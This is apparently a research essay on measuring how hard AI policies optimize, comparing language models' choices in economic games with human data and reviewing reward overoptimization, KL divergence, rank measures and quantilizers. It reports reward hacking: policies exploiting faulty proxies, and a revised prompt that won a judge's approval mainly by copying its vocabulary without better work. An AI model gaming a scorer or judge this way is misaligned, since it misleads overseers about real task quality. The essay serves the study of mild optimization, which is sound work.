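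## Where do language models' choices fall among human choices in economic games?

If people supply the reference distribution, as MIRI suggested for quantilizers, the bound on harm is based on the harm from ordinary human mistakes. People are hard to use as a reference for free text, because two people almost never write the same page. Economic games are much easier, because a player picks from a few options or names an amount of money, and the rules fix the payoffs. Thousands of people have already played these games, so we can count how often they make each choice.

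Four games come up repeatedly. In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the *ultimatum game*, the other player may reject the division, in which case neither gets anything. In the *trust game*, an investor passes money to a banker, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to send back. In the *public goods game*, four players choose how much to put into a common pot, and each receives half of the total. Putting in a dollar therefore costs the contributor 50 cents but pays the group two dollars.

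### Could a model's choice pass for a person's?

In *A Turing Test* (2023, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Mei, Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play these games. They added a one-player game about risk and a five-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but the pair does best if both cooperate. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who played on a classroom platform between 2015 and 2023. Each model played every role in at least 30 separate sessions, for imaginary money.

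Their test draws one choice from the model and one from a random person, then compares how common each is among people. Averaged over eight games and roles, GPT-4's choice was more common in 45.2% of comparisons and less common in 31.3%, with the rest tied, so it passed. GPT-3.5 failed because its choice was more common in only 30.0% of comparisons and less common in 45.3%.

Where the models differed from people, they were mostly more generous and cooperative. In the dictator game, people gave away an average of \$25.68 out of \$100, GPT-3.5 gave an average of \$35.17, and GPT-4 gave \$50 every time. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% for people. Many people gave nothing in the dictator game or contributed nothing in the public goods game, but neither model ever did.

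These are old models, and later ones don't all differ from people in the same direction. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four model families with the same human data. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less.

### A repetitive model isn't necessarily an extreme one

A model's average choice can lie well within the human range even though its choices vary far less than people's. Neither fact shows whether the model's choices rank high by payoff. Suppose that when people divide \$100, 30% give nothing, 10% give \$10, 15% give \$20, 10% give \$30, 5% give \$40, 28% give \$50 and 2% give everything. The average gift is \$25, close to the real average, and the median is \$20.

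| Policy | KL divergence from people (bits) | Average rank by own payoff (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 0 | 0.88 |
| Always gives \$20 | 2.74 | 0.86 |
| Always gives nothing | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Always gives \$50 | 1.84 | 0.03 |

The model that always makes the median choice has the largest divergence in the table, but its rank is almost the same as that of a policy that copies people. The model that always takes everything maximizes its own payoff, but its divergence is one bit smaller because twice as many people make that choice. The gap between the median model's divergence and its rank grows with a finer scale. If people could name any whole number of dollars and only 1% named the median, a model that always named it would have a divergence of 6.6 bits and a rank of about 1 bit.

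The Turing test doesn't usefully separate these policies either. Giving nothing is the most common choice in this example, so the selfish maximizer wins 70% of its comparisons and ties the rest. The median model loses 58% of its comparisons.

A model's low variance is also less strange than its divergence makes it seem. As Mei and colleagues point out, most of the human data consist of one choice per person, so the spread is between people, while a model's spread comes from asking the same model again. If every person in our example always repeated their own choice, the average person would diverge from the population by 2.4 bits, about as much as a model that always gives \$20. Low variance can still matter in practice, since millions of users may be dealing with copies of a model that always makes the same choice.

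### How much less do current models vary?

Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, on seven roles from Mei and colleagues' games. They compared these with *decision models*, a new kind of model that assigns a probability to each option without writing any text, and sorted the answers into ten bins.

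The language models won the Turing comparison 5 to 29 percentage points more often than the four leading decision models, and several won more often than people did. But their choices matched the spread of human choices less closely. The leading decision models were significantly closer to people in 79 of 80 comparisons by Wasserstein distance and in all 80 by KL divergence. Saxena and colleagues also compared the decision models with picking a bin at random, which was a strong baseline. The best decision model was only 2.4 percentage points of the range closer to people than random choice was, and one was 7.2 points further away.

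Their data on job choices illustrate the missing variation. Applicants for a call-centre job had chosen between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of applicants choosing each job shifted gradually, presumably because they valued flexibility differently. The language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. A maximizer with fixed preferences would do the same, but so would any one person who knew what flexibility was worth to them, and the wage gap at which the switch happened could be ordinary.

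Raising the temperature doesn't restore this kind of variation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play a *beauty contest*, where players name a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People's guesses averaged 36.7 and spread over several depths of reasoning. Someone who expects an average of 50 guesses 33, someone who expects others to think that way guesses 22, and so on. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Where temperature had an effect, it only widened the spread around a single guess. Pooling differently configured models worked better, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

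In *General Social Agents* (2025), a model without special instructions chose the same side in nearly all six two-option dictator games, although people were much more evenly divided.

### Some models can't randomize

One reason for the low variance, separate from payoffs, is that a model can fail to randomize even when told to. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, on *matching pennies*. In this game, one player wins by matching the other's choice, the other wins by not matching, and a predictable player can be exploited. In one task without an opponent, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4, reasoning step by step, picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies. With access to a random number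 generator, its average error over all the stated probabilities fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.9.

A model that can't randomize its choices will look far from any population whose choices vary, whether or not it is optimizing. Pooling replies across prompts can hide this gap. When the payoffs of the two options were symmetric, Gemma 4 chose whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies as the matching player. Foster had put each option first equally often, so each got exactly 50% of the pooled choices. The divergence from a population that splits evenly is zero for the pooled choices but 1 bit for every prompt. We should therefore calculate the divergence for each prompt before averaging.

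Showing the models their earlier choices corrected their totals but did not make the choices random. Told to mix two letters equally, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Ten flips of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time, so Gemma 4's choices diverge from coin-flipping by at least 2 bits per sequence.

People also concentrated their choices in one version of the same game. Foster raised the matching player's prize for one option to eight times the base prize. In theory, that player should still choose the option half the time, because the opponent will avoid it. The six models chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, as did 96% of the people in the original experiment. The models' divergence from people in this version is below 0.05 bits.

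### Which payoff should we rank by?

In games, the obvious scoring functions often conflict. We could rank a choice by the player's own payoff, by the players' combined payoff, or by a measure that also includes fairness.

Mei and colleagues estimated which payoff the models behaved as if they were maximizing. They gave weight $b$ to the player's own payoff and $1-b$ to the partner's, then looked for the $b$ at which the choices came closest to the best achievable result. The best-fitting $b$ was 0.5 for both models, equivalent to maximizing the two players' combined payoff, and 0.6 for people. The fit was closest for GPT-4 and least close for people.

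In the dictator game, a weight of 0.5 fits any behaviour equally well, because the total is \$100 however the dictator divides it. Mei and colleagues therefore also tried

$$U = \left(b\sqrt{\text{own payoff}} + (1-b)\sqrt{\text{partner's payoff}}\right)^2,$$

which favours more equal divisions. At $b = 0.5$ the best division is half each, and at $b = 0.6$ the dictator should keep \$69. The table gives the average rank in bits for the same four policies as before:

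| Policy | Own payoff | Joint payoff | Fairness-weighted, b = 0.5 | Fairness-weighted, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 0.88 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Always gives \$20 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.74 |
| Always gives nothing | 1.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Always gives \$50 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.84 | 0.79 |

The model that always gives half, as GPT-4 did, makes one of the least selfish choices available, which is also the best possible choice for a player who weights both payoffs equally. Changing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to make this model look unremarkable and the median model look like the stronger optimizer. The correction for multiple scores would subtract 3.5 bits for picking the best of eleven weights afterwards, which is more than any single choice in this table receives.

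Real data from the prisoner's dilemma show a similar reversal. When first moves are scored by the player's own payoff, GPT-4 averages 0.07 bits and people average 0.48, so GPT-4 seems to be barely optimizing. When they are scored by joint payoff, GPT-4 averages 1.05 bits, close to the maximum of 1.15, and people average 0.52.

Even with the score fixed, the same choice can rank differently in different games. GPT-4 offered half in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. This cost it money as a dictator, but in the ultimatum game it earned \$45.98 on average against human partners, compared with \$33.51 for human proposers, because people often reject lower offers. Mei and colleagues' best-fitting weight for the ultimatum game was 1, which represents pure self-interest. As the responder, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as \$1. Fewer than one person in five would accept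 that little, so this answer counts as more than 2.3 bits when scored by own payoff.

A player's own payoff also depends on who else is playing. In the beauty contest, perfectly rational players who all know that the others are rational would guess 0. Against people who average 36.7, the target is 24.5, so a guess of 0 misses by that much, while the guess of 44.44 from Teo's largest model misses by about 20. Teo cites a 2025 experiment in which frontier models guessed around 18, which would miss by 6.5. If we ranked guesses by their distance from the theoretical solution of 0, we would reward a strategy that loses to real people.

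### When models do earn more than people

Repeated games give a model more opportunity to rank high among people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against the same bots, which had exploitable habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed habits, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people were winning about as often as these three models. The smaller GPT-OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

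To find out why, Wang and colleagues used an automated search for short programs that predict each player's moves. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the program for GPT-5.1 was even more detailed. These programs are hypotheses about how the players choose, not direct observations of their internal processes.

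We have to rank players by their total winnings rather than their single moves, because a poor player and an excellent one may both play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The excellent player wins most rounds by timing those moves well. The human sample is too small to measure strong optimization, though. If the 411 people were spread evenly over the 15 bots, about 27 faced each one, and if a model outscored all 27, we could be 95% confident of only 3.3 bits of optimization. The people were also not experts, so some of those bits would reflect practice at the game.

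The maximum score is even lower in single-move games. In our dictator example, 30% of people make the most selfish choice available, so no model can score more than 1.74 bits by being selfish.

Measuring how closely choices follow the payoffs across many games may be more informative. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested a Qwen2.5 base model, its instruct version, Llama-3.1 and GPT-OSS on all 144 two-player, two-option games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from worst to best. The first three responded to differences in payoff about twice as strongly as people did. A fitted model of reasoning depth placed those three, like people, near level 1, where a player chooses the best reply to an opponent who picks at random. GPT-OSS, which reasons before answering, had a depth of about 2, but its response to payoff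 differences was in the human range. A model can therefore resemble people in reasoning depth but not in sensitivity to payoffs, or the reverse.

The Qwen2.5 pair suggests that behavioural measures in general can miss internal differences between models. The base and instruct versions chose almost identically, so comparing their choices would reveal hardly any divergence. But Ferraz and colleagues located an internal signal for how strongly the payoffs favoured an option, and adding this signal to the payoffs improved predictions of the instruct model's choices but not the base model's.

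### The same game in different words

Models' choices, like people's, depend on how a game is presented. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 usually accepted \$1 in the ultimatum game when prompted to act as a mathematician, and usually demanded \$50 when prompted to act as a legislator. The payoffs were the same, but its answer moved from one of the least demanding to a typical human one.

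Those prompts at least called for a different character. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) changed only details that shouldn't matter, such as whether a player is "Employee 47" or "Player A". They used seven kinds of game and five models, including GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they used its choices under some wordings to fit a rule that predicts choices from the payoffs, and tested the rule on a wording they had held back. Then they compared that rule with one fitted directly to the held-back wording.

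The transferred rule often predicted worse. Asking the models to reason step by step helped on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did better than the others. Dong and colleagues argue that a model whose choices change with irrelevant wording can't be choosing what its evaluator wants in every version, at least where there is a single best way to choose. A rank measured with one wording therefore applies only to that wording. A sensible test would use many wordings and report how much the rank varies between them, ideally with people playing the reworded games too.

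### Are the models reciting known results?

The dictator and ultimatum games appear in many textbooks, so a model's training data may include both the theory and the experiments. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the textbook solution to a famous game, while people depart from it because they can't do the full calculation. If so, playing the textbook solution doesn't show that a model would find the best option in a game that wasn't in its training data.

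The account doesn't fit the dictator game well. The textbook solution for a selfish player is to give nothing, but GPT-4 gave half. Foster's results also fit the account poorly. In every Gemma 4 reply that Foster sampled and read from the games with unequal prizes, the model worked out the textbook solution, which is to randomize, and then gave a reason to pick one option anyway. The models responded to their own prize in much the same way at a multiplier of 4, which is not one of the two payoff ratios Foster took from the original experiment.

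A model could instead recite how people played, which would make it look more ordinary, whereas reciting the theory would make it look like a stronger optimizer than it is in unfamiliar situations. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their models probably saw the published human results in training. Even so, most of the language models failed to match the spread of human choices.

New games with unfamiliar payoffs would reduce both problems, but they would have no human data for comparison until someone paid a few thousand people to play them.

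## Do these measures tell mild from strong optimization?

To test whether a measure tracks optimization strength, we need policies whose optimization an experimenter can turn up or down, for example by changing $n$ in best-of-n, $q$ in a quantilizer or the number of training steps. GPT-4's rank among people when dividing the \$100 can't provide this test, because nobody controlled how strongly GPT-4 was optimizing. A good measure should rise as optimization increases and give similar values to equally optimized policies, whichever method produced them. It should also help predict when further optimization will begin to harm the true goal.

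### Divergence within a single method

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used GPT-3 models that had learned from examples to follow instructions. A 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, and its score was the *gold reward*. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The smaller models' scores were the *proxy rewards*. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

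The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gains in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors erode them. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The square root is a natural scale because the average score can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then successfully used it to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

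For one method and one proxy, divergence mostly distinguishes mild from strong optimization. It rose almost steadily during training, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same divergence.

The curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold reward of −0.34, while the top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward isn't entirely reliable either, since it was higher for the pothole than for the sponge.

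With a better proxy, gold reward peaks at a much higher divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at $e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}$ nats. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and lowering $\beta$ by a fifth moves it to 20 nats.

Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances $d$ covered in each round add up, the formula implies that $k$ rounds multiply the divergence at the peak by $k^2$. Four rounds would multiply it by 16, though Gao and colleagues expect this pattern to break down when the rounds become too short.

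### Different methods at the same divergence

This agreement does not hold across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, and more before the gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with $\ln n$. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the result of the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A divergence that takes best-of-n past its peak gold reward may therefore be harmless in reinforcement learning.

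Proxy reward was a better scale than divergence for comparing the two methods. At the same proxy reward, their gold rewards were much more similar, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later reached a higher peak gold reward. This favours ranks over divergence, because an output's rank rises with its proxy reward.

But the KL penalty gave the opposite result. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far a policy had moved. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, we should compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n by proxy reward or rank, but compare runs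 with different penalties by divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in summarizing models trained with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones in the dataset. Models with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their divergence grew. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted them about as well as the formula did.

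Policy size mattered a great deal here. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than larger models did with the same penalty, and it began to deteriorate almost immediately. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model hardly deteriorated at all. This differs from Gao and colleagues' result, probably because these methods use the policy itself as an implicit reward model, so a small policy is also a poor proxy.

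The usual training statistics were even less helpful than divergence. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate.

### The safe divergence depends on the proxy

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they couldn't find a simple formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy with divergence $K$ can then raise the average true reward by at most

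$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the usual one from divergence. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the other responses, so choosing among them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the highest-reward response among the $2pM$ relevant ones. The highest of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean.

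Suppose $p = 0.01$. With 600 comparisons, the second limit takes effect at 2.6 nats, and the true reward can rise by at most 2.3 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, it takes effect at 8.7 nats, and the maximum gain is 4.2 standard deviations. A divergence of 5 nats is more than the small dataset can support, but with the large one it leaves possible gains unused. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with $\log(pM)$. To convert this into nats, we need to know $p$, which roughly represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. We can't simply look up its value for a real dataset.

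They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter instruct model, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied the proxies' training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by changing the number of prompts. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to pick the best of $N$, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of $N$.

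For the smallest proxy, this highest gain rose almost exactly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$). $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted much worse ($R^2 = 0.803$ and $0.571$). The pattern also held, with a looser fit, when added noise reversed about a third of the labels.

This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well (0.990), and slightly better with noisy labels, as expected given that $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ are almost perfectly correlated between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. However, the square-root version fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

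The fits also concern the *height* of the peak, but a developer deciding when to stop needs to know the divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold reward, which a developer can't do in practice. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of at most 8.0 nats, by a formula that Beirami and colleagues proved is an upper bound, so Aouad and colleagues would have missed any peak beyond that.

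Their theory doesn't predict a decline either. Its lower bounds use a proxy equal to the best estimate of true reward that can be made from the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder can't reduce the expected true reward, because the proxy and the true reward have the same average under every policy. The theory explains why gains stop, but the later decline must come from proxies that are worse than the best estimate.

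They got similar results from best-of-n and from exponential tilting, which is the ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But they tilted by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, without training a policy, so the comparison doesn't test the difference Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and actual training.

Even so, the two sets of experiments rule out a universal threshold, such as counting anything above 10 nats as strong optimization. The true reward may still be rising at 10 nats if the proxy is good, but a poor proxy may make it fall long before that. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, its score can grow without limit while the divergence stays negligible.

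### A small change in the wrong direction

Divergence also doesn't measure which outputs become more likely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a language model: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. Each can exploit a scorer's mistakes, and Wahi argues that we can't determine from divergence alone which is the most vulnerable.

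A policy can diverge less from the reference than another policy and still gain more from a scoring error. In this example, three outputs are equally likely under the reference and equally worthless, but the scorer mistakenly gives the second output 1 point and the others 0. One policy gives the outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, while another gives them 0.33, 0.4 and 0.27. The first has a divergence of 0.280 nats and the second only 0.013. Yet the second policy averages 0.4 undeserved points, compared with 0.15 for the first, because it makes the wrongly scored output more likely.

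A small divergence limits the damage somewhat. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width $w$, a policy with divergence $K$ can increase the average error by at most $w\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats and the whole range at 2 nats, where it is no longer informative.

Wahi also gives an example with five outputs, whose base probabilities range from 50% to 0.5%, and two faulty proxies. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. Proxy B overrates the most common one, which is worthless. We can calculate what best-of-8 does with each:

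| | True reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.31 | 0 |
| Best-of-8 with proxy A | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Best-of-8 with proxy B | 0.003 | 0.67 |

The policy that moved less did far worse. With proxy A, the true reward peaks at eight samples and eventually falls to 0.10 when many more are drawn. With proxy B, the true reward falls from the start. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues found an imperfect proxy can also produce steady improvement, or a decline followed by an improvement, so the true reward doesn't always rise and then fall.

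The length of a prompt edit is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's behaviour. A one-line instruction can change nearly every answer, while a long addition may change almost none. In a production system that Wahi describes, one revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model became no more precise at finding defects, which was its task. Wahi's paper contains no new experiments on language models, but its counterexamples don't depend on such experiments.

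### Quantilizers with a known q

Carey tested policies whose intended degree of optimization was known in advance, in three tasks where the true reward could be calculated:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human demonstrations | What the optimizer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | To stay on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | To lean forward and fall over |
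| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | To trap the ball between two bumpers |

The optimizers were reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy reward. For the quantilizers, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction $q$, with $q$ between 0.5 and 0.01. Another network imitated all the demonstrations.

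In all three tasks, the optimizers got high proxy rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilizers got higher true rewards than the optimizers, as we would hope from mild optimization. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, one of those two tasks, so it didn't predict where the quantilizers would succeed.

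The proxy reward rose as $q$ fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. One likely reason is a lack of data. The top 1% of the demonstrations was 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and only four in Video Pinball. A network trained on four games may play differently from all of them, so its actual $q$ could be far from 0.01.

Carey reported average rewards instead of ranking the trained policies' runs among the demonstrations, so we can't tell how faithful these quantilizers were. A faithful quantilizer's runs would be spread evenly over the top fraction $q$ of the demonstrations, while a poor imitation's would often rank below it.

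### What a rank can't separate

Even a perfectly measured rank depends on both how hard a policy optimizes and what it is able to do. A weak maximizer ranks low because it can't find better options, while a satisficer with a very high threshold ranks high even though it stops once it clears the threshold.

Suppose a maximizer writes several drafts, each as good as a random base-model sample, and submits the best. A satisficer submits the first draft that would be in the base model's top 10%, or its best draft if none is. Their average ranks depend on how many drafts they can write:

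| Drafts allowed | Satisficer (bits) | Maximizer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,024 | 4.8 | 10.8 |

With four drafts, the satisficer and the maximizer have almost identical averages. Allowing more drafts separates them, because the satisficer doesn't need the extra ones. Measuring how a policy's rank changes with extra time, samples or tools is therefore more informative than measuring its rank once. But the result depends on the satisficer's threshold. If that threshold were the top millionth, the satisficer would keep improving far beyond 1,024 drafts and would look like a maximizer throughout this test.

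Trained models can all rank high among the base model's samples even on a task that is easy for them, because the base model may rarely do something as simple as follow the required answer format. Also ranking their outputs among a competent instruct model's samples would reveal when this happens.

### A test with policies of known type

A proper validation would use policies whose type we know, adjusted to have the same average score so that the average alone can't distinguish them. The table compares four such policies. The base model's scores follow a normal distribution, and every policy averages 1.77 standard deviations above the base model's mean. The threshold-seeker improves a draft in small steps and stops as soon as it passes its threshold, so all its outputs fall between the top 3.5% and the top 4.25% of the base model's outputs. The erratic maximizer finds an output in the top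 millionth 36% of the time and otherwise copies the base model.

| Policy | Average rank (bits) | In the top 1% | Outside the top 10% | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.098 | 4.8 | 10% | 0% | 2.3 |
| Threshold-seeker | 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 4.9 |
| Best-of-16 | 4.9 | 15% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Erratic maximizer | 8.6 | 36% | 58% | 4.3 |

The average rank identifies only the erratic maximizer. KL divergence does worse, since the threshold-seeker has the largest divergence even though it never produces an output in the top 1%. Its divergence is large because its outputs are tightly bunched, while the base model's are spread over the whole range.

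The shape of the rank distribution distinguishes all four. The threshold-seeker's ranks form a narrow band. The quantilizer's ranks are spread evenly up to a sharp edge at $q$. Best-of-16's ranks have no such edge, and it sometimes returns a mediocre output when all 16 samples are mediocre. The erratic maximizer's outputs fall into two groups, one ordinary and one at the extreme top.

Telling the quantilizer from best-of-16 also takes fairly little compute, because they differ most around the top 10%, where 1,000 base-model samples estimate a rank well. Best-of-16 would put 15 outputs in a row inside the top 10% less than 5% of the time. Only the erratic maximizer's outputs need the compute-heavy estimates of extreme ranks, and even without those estimates it is easy to see that its outputs beat every sample.

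Some types of optimizer are indistinguishable on a single prompt. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal by Benjamin Kolb, points out that a threshold-seeker is a quantilizer if it redraws from the reference distribution until a draw meets its threshold.

Varying the difficulty of prompts can distinguish a policy that redraws until it reaches a fixed score from a quantilizer. Suppose the base model's scores average 0 on hard prompts and 1 on easy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A policy that redraws until it scores at least 2 keeps the top 2.3% of samples on the hard prompts and the top 16% on the easy ones. A quantilizer with the same overall average score keeps the top 6.5% on both. The test should look for a cutoff in the ranks on each kind of prompt separately, because pooling the ranks would blur it.

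These results depend on ranking outputs by the score that the policies optimize. If our score has a correlation of 0.8 with theirs, both the quantilizer and best-of-16 in the table fall outside the top 10% about 43% of the time, so that cutoff no longer distinguishes them.

Building the policies is feasible. Best-of-n needs only a scorer and samples, or a model trained with BOND. For quantilizers, Kolb proposes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a reward that levels off smoothly at a threshold, so that scoring far above it adds almost no reward. The more sharply the reward levels off, the closer the ideal policy comes to a quantilizer. Analysts who don't know which policy is which could then try to identify them from their outputs and ranks, first with a fixed number of samples and then with more.

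An experimenter could test whether the measures predict harm by planting an exploit, an output that has the highest proxy score but a very low true value, and that the base model produces once in 10,000 samples. The quantilizer in the table would use the exploit at most 0.1% of the time and best-of-16 about 0.16% of the time, while a maximizer that reliably finds the highest score would always use it. If the rank distributions measured before planting the exploit predicted how often each policy used it afterwards, that would be strong evidence that the measures predict harm.

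No published study appears to have run this test on language models. Carey's experiments come closest. They have known values of $q$ and a computable true reward, but they lack ranks, threshold-seekers and matched average scores. Kolb's proposal would compare quantilizing and ordinary reinforcement learning agents in environments with deliberate reward hacks, but it has no results.
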